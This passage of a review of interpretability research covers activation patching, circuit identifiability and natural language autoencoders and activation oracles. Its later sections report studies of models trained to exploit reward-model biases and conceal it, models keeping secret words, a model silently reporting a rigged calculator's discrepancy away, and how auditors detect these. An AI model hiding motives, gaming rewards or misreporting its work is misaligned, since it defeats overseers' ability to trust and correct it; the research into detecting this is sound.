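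Makelov and colleagues also found such a direction in GPT-2's name-completion task. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching one direction in an MLP reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole output increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and that they interpret effects with independent support as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

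Both sides can be right about different claims. The patch shows that the network responds to the direction, but not that it used the direction on the inputs in the experiment. A dormant route might still become active on untested inputs. In the toy network, however, no input can activate the second entry, so the claim that the network uses the direction is false. For a language model, the way to support Wu and colleagues' reading is to find ordinary text that activates the route.

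Tanyel and Ayvaz have since shown that the problem is not limited to rare cases. They studied distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it produces the source's answer. Patching such a direction often changed the output more than patching the entire activation. For one film review in a small Qwen model, patching a trained direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 0.86 times the effect of replacing the whole input, compared with about 0.10 times for patching the whole activation there, even in the most favourable setting. When they held the attention weights fixed, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared.

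The effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. Training that rewards a larger effect favours directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole, and the excess mostly disappeared when the researchers trained for a fixed target instead. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside that of any learned direction. This comparison would reveal the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not with the one in the toy network, where the misleading patch and the complete patch have exactly the same effect.

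### Causal tracing and editing

Causal tracing applies patching at many layers and positions in turn and maps where patching changes the answer most. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how models recall facts, and developed a way to edit a fact by changing a model's weights. A natural interpretation of the map is that the layer with the largest effect stores the fact. If so, that layer should be a good place to edit the fact.

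Hase and colleagues tested this expectation in 2023 and found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where editing a fact will work. The tracing results can still be correct, because replacing an activation for one prompt and permanently changing a layer's weights are different interventions, and measuring the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other. But the finding weakens the claim that the fact is stored where tracing locates it, which was the reason to expect the two to agree. A component can affect the output without storing the fact, just as covering a projector's lens removes the picture even though the film is elsewhere.

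The same problem could affect edits meant to make models safer. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that training rewards an edit for its effect on the output when the aim is to remove a behaviour, just as it does for their learned directions. The edit might block the behaviour by a route the model does not normally use and leave the normal route in place. They have not tested this. A test would need a standard of comparison for edits, like the one whole-activation patching provides for directions.

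## When several explanations fit the same records

Patching can show that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, but other circuits might reproduce it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually write as if there were only one such circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote of discovering "the circuit" for name completion. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's own standards ever narrow the possible explanations to one.

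### Identifiability

The question comes from statistics. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. It is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ ⟹ P_θ ≠ P_θ′

so that different parameters always give different distributions of observations. Suppose two parcels weigh a and b kilograms, and a slightly inaccurate scale shows only their total. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 2) then give exactly the same distribution of readings. A thousand more readings would pin down the total but reveal nothing about how it divides. The sum a + b is identifiable, while a and b are not.

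An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on which algorithm the network runs or which parts run it. An explanation of whole layers and an explanation of single neurons can both be true, so they don't count as incompatible.

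### Two circuits in a four-neuron network

The function "exclusive or" (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here is an invented network that computes it with four hidden neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(A − B)

h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

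| A, B | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Full score | Score from h₁ and h₂ | Score from h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A common test of a circuit is to delete the rest of the network and count how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's. Both pairs of neurons pass with no errors, but they use different algorithms. h₁ and h₂ compute "at least one input is on, but not both", while h₃ and h₄ compute "A without B, or B without A".

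Even if we look only at h₁ and h₂, we can interpret the last step as computing either "h₁ is on and h₂ is off" or "h₁ and h₂ differ". These rules disagree only when h₁ is off and h₂ is on, and no input produces that combination.

Deleting single neurons from the full network shows that both circuits are incomplete. Without h₁, the network still answers correctly, but it should make errors if the first circuit were the full explanation. Without h₂, it wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on, even though the second circuit does not use h₂. Wang and colleagues tested the completeness of their own circuit by looking for discrepancies like these.

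### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, meaning ways to assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron. That gives 45,543 explanations in total.

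Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They measured the match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An experimenter patches the chosen neurons with their values from another input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and counts how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to assign an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

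When they repeated the study with networks of different sizes, the median number of explanations rose steeply.

| Method | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. This gives some hope that language models also have fewer explanations, since they have to do many things with the same neurons. But a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

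Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all four formulas that passed. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "neither 'both' nor 'none'", occupy the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0, so few people would call them competing explanations. But the listed formulas also differ in which neurons compute "at least one", which is a real disagreement about the network.

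The study's assumptions also limit what it proves. The explanations all consist of logic gates, and a circuit can pass the tests even if the parts it leaves out affect the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that rules this out. Preferring the simplest circuit wouldn't be enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

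The algorithm-first search is based on causal abstraction, a theory that says a network implements an algorithm if changes to its internal states have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm's variables. A variable need not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers can transform a layer's activations with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, then patch some of the transformed numbers and transform the result back. In distributed alignment search, φ is linear.

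Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm that gives the right answers then fits every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
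- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces different activations, so φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, return the value the algorithm's variable would have, and after the patch map to an activation that produces the required answer. The fit is therefore no evidence of how the network computes. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

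The theorem doesn't cover networks with random weights, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about them is experimental. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on Mary-and-John sentences. Their algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the recipient. With a complex enough φ, IIA reached or approached 100% in untrained models of every size tested. With a linear φ, IIA came close to 100% only in fully trained models, and it rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

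In the untrained models, φ had evidently learned the task itself. Running the method on random networks can reveal this, and so can testing on new names. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from φ's training data.

Requiring φ to be linear avoids the trivial result, but it assumes the network encodes information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues say their results make linear encoding intuitively attractive, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

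### Missing data and weak tests

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fails to decide between that theory and a rival. More evidence often helps. For example, a wet street fits both rain and a burst pipe, but checking the next street could help decide between them. Méloux and colleagues had no more evidence to gather, because they knew every weight in their networks and could run every combination of inputs. The ambiguity therefore came from the standards they were testing.

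The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that the same is true of rival explanations of a network. Deleting h₁ does distinguish the two circuits in the four-neuron network, so they are not an example of this.

The two readings of the last step are harder to tell apart. An experimenter can force h₁ off and h₂ on in the first circuit. The resulting score of −2 favours "h₁ is on and h₂ is off". But the network never enters that state on its own, so it is doubtful that the result describes how it computes XOR. The same doubt arises when patching a direction activates a dormant route.

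### Claims about every explanation that fits

When the evidence fits several explanations, researchers can still make claims that hold for all of them, just as someone who can't determine a and b separately can still report a + b. Of the fifteen ways to keep one or more of the four-neuron network's hidden neurons, six reproduce its answers, and all six include both h₁ and h₂ or both h₃ and h₄. Researchers can therefore say that any part of this network that computes XOR on its own contains one of these pairs, but the test doesn't justify saying that the network computes XOR with h₁ and h₂.

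Statisticians also accept answers that are unique up to a symmetry. For instance, if someone rotated every activation in a transformer's residual stream and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it, the model would behave the same, leaving aside some rescaling. After the rotation, a claim about the angle between two activations would still hold, but a claim about the fourth entry of an activation would not.

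In their later paper on dead salmons and interpretability, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how probability is spread over the remaining explanations. If two explanations predict every record equally well, their relative odds under Bayes' rule stay the same however many records are collected. More data therefore reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but not the uncertainty about which of the two explanations is correct.

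Joshi and colleagues argue that a paper contributes more if it makes narrower claims and states which explanations fit its evidence equally well (the equivalence class) than if its wording implies stronger evidence than it reports.

Nobody can list every circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, however, so researchers need a substitute. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes one for companies that file interpretability claims with a regulator. The company lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend and runs all N combinations. Published code, which must not be a language model, then turns each result into a claim. If n_c analyses support claim c, the company reports

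π* = max_c n_c / N

which is the share that supports the most common claim. If 130 of 200 analyses place a circuit in the same layers (invented numbers), π* is 0.65, and the claim would fail a rule that tolerates 5% disagreement.

A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is correct. But a high π* shows only that the analyses agree, and they might all share a flaw, such as a test that does not account for what happens outside the circuit. The evidence for the proposal so far comes from one model and one task, where circuit claims did not hold under this kind of variation.

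### The case for a true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network that generalises has picked up structure from its training data, and they argue that its internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour. They call the idealised version of that explanation the ur-explanation and think researchers should try to extract it.

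Explanatory faithfulness measures how closely the activations an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own activations over some data. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ is behaviourally faithful, but it gives no values for h₃ and h₄, so the stricter standard correctly counts it as incomplete.

The stricter standard doesn't guarantee a single answer. Both readings of the last step in that circuit imply the same activations for every input. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would also match those activations while explaining nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and want explanations to be compact and illuminating too, but they concede that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it.

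Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument for realism adapts Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. They apply it first to networks, which could hardly predict so well if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then argue that a researcher's explanation is unlikely to have succeeded by luck if it predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions.

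That is a good reason to trust a successful explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. The XOR network had 45,543 circuit explanations that passed because it had redundant parts and the tests were lenient, not because of luck. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly reply that far fewer would pass a test at every layer, but more than one might still pass.

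### Explanations as useful models

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network, which researchers estimate from records much as they would estimate a parameter. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e has the lowest average error

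L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

where q(C) is the true answer to question q about the network C, and S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from accepted symmetries. They write that "there is no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network", but once researchers have made the three choices, which explanation does best is an objective matter.

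Which explanations fit depends on the questions asked. If people ask only what the four-neuron network outputs for each input, all six circuits have zero error. If they also ask what happens after deleting each neuron, only the full network has zero error, and it is not a simplification. Harder questions leave fewer rival explanations, but they can also rule out every explanation simple enough to be useful.

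*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. It discusses measuring how well an explanation fits concepts that experts already use, such as a clinical scoring system. Doctors can act on such an explanation more easily. But if several explanations fit the records, the most familiar one will score highest on this measure, whether or not the model works that way.

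Realists can object that people judge an explanation's usefulness by the cases they have tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of just-so stories that match a network's behaviour on some inputs but mislead people about the rest. Nobody can check every input, and a model scheming against its users might behave well whenever someone tested it. Pragmatists can reply that a useful explanation must also predict the network's behaviour under new inputs and interventions.

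The pragmatists' strongest objection is that realists can't tell the true explanation from a rival that passes all the same tests. This seems right to the extent that believing in a true explanation doesn't make any experiment more informative. The realists' worry about untested inputs is more urgent for safety, but both sides would have to address it with the same experiments.

Williams and colleagues side mostly with the pragmatists. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

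This argument about levels is persuasive, but accounts at different levels can all be true together. The argument doesn't help anyone choose between two circuits made of the same kind of parts. Their advice to map where a model's behaviour breaks down is more useful here, because algorithms that agree on ordinary inputs can fail in different ways. One example is the test in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names.

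### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to help evaluate models, for example by detecting faulty mechanisms behind outputs that look fine. In *Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, they argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. Both camps can accept these requirements, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and prediction is one of the pragmatists' main tests.

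These standards are enough to reject the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models. An unrestricted φ could produce a good fit on familiar names whatever the model had learned, so that test could not have falsified the claim that the models implemented the algorithm. The claim also failed to predict what would happen with new names.

More than one explanation can meet the standards. "h₁ and h₂ are sufficient to compute XOR" is falsifiable and reproducible, and it correctly predicts what the two neurons do on their own. The same is true of the claim that h₃ and h₄ are sufficient. "h₁ and h₂ are the network's mechanism for XOR" is also falsifiable, but it wrongly predicts that the network will fail without h₁.

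## Activations put into English by a second model

Researchers usually find out what an activation contains by using a probe, which covers one property at a time, or sparse features, which someone has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026), from a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduces a method that needs neither. The team trained a language model to describe an activation in English and scored each description by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from it. The descriptions read like interpretations, but the score measures only how much of the activation they preserve.

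### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor.

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and save its activation h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h inserted where one token's embedding would normally go. It generates a description z of four or five short passages.
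3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, processes z and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to reduce it, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions with a low error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

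Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. In an invented example, if always predicting h̄ gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Unmodified copies of a model produce nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stops. This training typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbalizer's style close to that of the summaries. The descriptions read like reports of a model's thoughts because the verbalizer learned that style from another model's guesses about them.

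### What the round trip tests

A transcription must follow from the original record and contain enough information to recover it. Reconstructing an activation from its English description tests only the second requirement. A reconstruction score of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the reconstructor learned to interpret the descriptions during the same training that produced them.

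If a verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" and its reconstructor undid the swap, the reconstructions and the score would stay the same, but a human reader would get everything about rewards backwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the activation. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

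A description could also score well by copying the original text, because the reconstructor could compute much the same activation from that text. Descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they can't copy all of it, because they are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

To check for hidden codes, the Anthropic team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect a code that consistently swapped two meanings, because the swap would survive translation.

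Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from characterising it. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation, so a false account of the state's purpose could score as well as the true one. They accept that the characterising words can change the reconstruction, but the score then depends on where those words move the estimate, not on whether they are true.

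One of the Anthropic team's own experiments fits this argument. The team deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much the error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. That claim is false, but it can help the reconstructor because it roughly indicates the passage's topic. The differences were noisy, and the experiment did not cover claims about the model's processing.

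### Rewriting "rabbit" as "mouse"

Interventions on the original model provide better evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor (AR) and took the difference:

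Δ = AR(z_mouse) − AR(z_rabbit)

They added this difference to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

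The difference might have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment used an edit that did not name the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions of one activation and steered with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector.

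This is good evidence against a swapped code for "rewarded" and "penalised", but it doesn't establish what kind of state the description refers to. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might respond the same way to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Useful descriptions with false details

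In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured separately how informative descriptions are and how many of their claims the source text supports. To measure informativeness, they gave a language model only the description and asked it questions about the source text, such as what its topic or tense was, or which of ten passages came next. To measure support, they had the language model split each description into single claims and compare them with the source text. They tested the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models.

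| Model described | Correct on classification | Correct continuation out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description of the activation gave his full name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would correctly learn that the text reveals a person's real name, but would get the name wrong. In this way, most of a description's claims can be false while it remains useful for classifying the text.

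Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own using Anthropic's method. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects both rose. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations were calculated across successive stages of training, so anything else that grew during training would also correlate with the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own systems. Neither group found the decrease one would expect if the score rewarded accuracy.

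The descriptions became more specific during training. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that differ on one point, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the language model a question about that point. The correct text's description became more helpful than the other text's, but most of this growing difference came from the wrong description becoming more misleading. Late in training, the correct description gave an improvement of only 0.31 to 0.49 nats (a unit of information) over no description, while a certain and correct answer would have been an improvement of 0.69.

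Lek and colleagues also cite July 2026 work in which Zhang and Turner found that autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. A good score therefore does not single out one account, just as many circuits can reproduce a small network's behaviour.

Checking claims against the source text doesn't establish whether they are true of the model's state. The figures of 76% to 93% leave out claims about hidden computation, such as a plan to rhyme on "rabbit", so they don't show how often those claims are false. A claim that the text doesn't support can also be right about the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. By Lek and colleagues' measure, "the user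 is Russian" would count as confabulation. Yet the references to Russian led the Anthropic team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

A verbalizer can also add information that the activation does not contain. Because it is a full language model, it can infer from an activation that a text mentions Paris and then add that the text concerns France. The text supports the addition, but the original model may not have represented France.

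### Information that the score ignores

Lek and colleagues show with a small example that the score can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor has to answer with a single vector u of length 1. Its error is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u

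For any u, the products h·u for right and left cancel, so the average error is 2. With no description, all four products cancel and the average error is also 2, so the description "horizontal" does not reduce the error.

"Right or up" also rules out two directions, but the mean of the remaining two is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. The best answer points the same way as that mean, and its average error is 2 − 2 × 0.71, or about 0.59. The two descriptions are equally informative, but only the one whose remaining candidates lie close together improves the score.

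Their proposed replacement gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the original could have been either right or up, and the description "horizontal" identifies it as right. In their three models, this method kept most of the gains in usefulness and lowered the share of claims with no support in the text from 78–84% to 61–73%. The reward still does not require the descriptions to be true.

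Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. In a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. False claims about the text became much rarer. Applying this reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague and hedged.

The short phase made the autoencoder less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to an activation. Such a concept is in the activation but not in the text, so rewarding accuracy about the text may discourage the kind of report that makes the method worth using.

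Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can get worse while the reconstruction score improves. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer. With further training they became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, for oracles that they trained on about a million examples. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations enter the oracle. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the activation r at each placeholder becomes

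r + s‖r‖ h/‖h‖

where h is an activation from the model under study and s sets the strength. The oracle therefore receives the direction of h but not its length.

An autoencoder generates a description without being asked a question, whereas the question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian might say yes because this sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the questions could change their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points.

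An oracle can also be right without revealing anything about the other model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words, including one that trains a model to answer questions about activations. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the trained version of Llama 3.1 averaged 64%. An ordinary copy that saw only the text also averaged 64%.

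To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts only to the model under study. Neither method then gave any correct answers. When they instead taught the facts only to the describing model, the two methods scored between 12% and 50%. A faithful report of the studied model's knowledge would have scored zero, because that model had never learned the facts. Guessing may explain some of the correct answers, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

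Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, where the issue takes a different form. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two have nearly the same knowledge. This makes it hard to tell whether a fact in the description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

Two later studies suggest that autoencoders do draw on the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy ("queen" here) in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never named the subtracted word. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording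 of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. A stronger model could extract much of this information from the text, but Qwen3-8B could not report it reliably when asked directly.

### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles can indicate when they are right. Each model they used had been fine-tuned to hint at one of twenty secret words without naming it. They gave the models the same text whatever the secret word, so an oracle that ignored the activations could be right only one time in twenty.

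They measured confidence in several ways, including asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed, and comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to the twenty possible words. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the measure is useless.

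| Oracle | Right in free text | Stated number | Agreement of 20 answers | Scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle stated a confidence of 100 for essentially every answer but was right only about a fifth of the time. Agreement between samples was much better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched how often the answers were right. It also doesn't require a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have.

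Discarding answers on which too few samples agree also makes the remaining answers more accurate. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time on a secret-word task. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but they had to discard four-fifths of the cases.

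### Why silence does not show absence

A concept may be in the activation even when an oracle fails to name it. In Torrielli and colleagues' study, when an oracle's free-text answer named none of the twenty candidates, it was often a generic word such as "secret" or "password". Scoring the candidates identified the secret word in a third to a half of these cases.

Training can make such omissions systematic. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret averaged 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

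A probe could still identify the word from the activations inside those oracles, so the information had reached them. Removing the effect of fine-tuning from some middle layers made the right word more probable again. The oracles may have failed because the word was present throughout training and so never helped to distinguish one correct answer from another. The study covers one model and five words, but it shows a weakness in measuring confidence by agreement between samples. These oracles often gave a high probability to a wrong word, so twenty samples could agree on it.

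An autoencoder's descriptions can omit things for other reasons. They cover one layer, and even a high score leaves part of the activation unexplained. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for six models with secret words, descriptions included the word more reliably when the activation came from an earlier layer than the one the autoencoder was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in it.

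### The developers' case and its limits

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the developers make more modest claims for its practical use. In their tests, claims about themes were more accurate than specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to recurring claims, and checking findings by independent methods. Recurrence is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all.

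Their case studies follow this advice. In one, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The team then traced which sparse features influenced the answer and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model processed the question. This method does not depend on the verbalizer, so its result is separate evidence for the same explanation.

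The developers also tested whether descriptions help an automated auditor find a hidden motive. The audited model was a version of Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic's earlier auditing experiments. Its training data included fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

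This is an improvement, although the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer was also a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned from the fictional documents too. When a description named the fictional study, the idea may have come from the verbalizer's parameters rather than the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because either source reveals something the audited model has learned, but it weakens the claim that the model was using the idea at that moment. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation has some effect on the description.

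Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are least available in the cases that most need them. Researchers could confirm the hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 because someone had put it there, but they have no such known answer for a model in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. They would also use the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. That rate may not be a minimum, because the verbalizer could be more accurate about the model's state than about names in the text.

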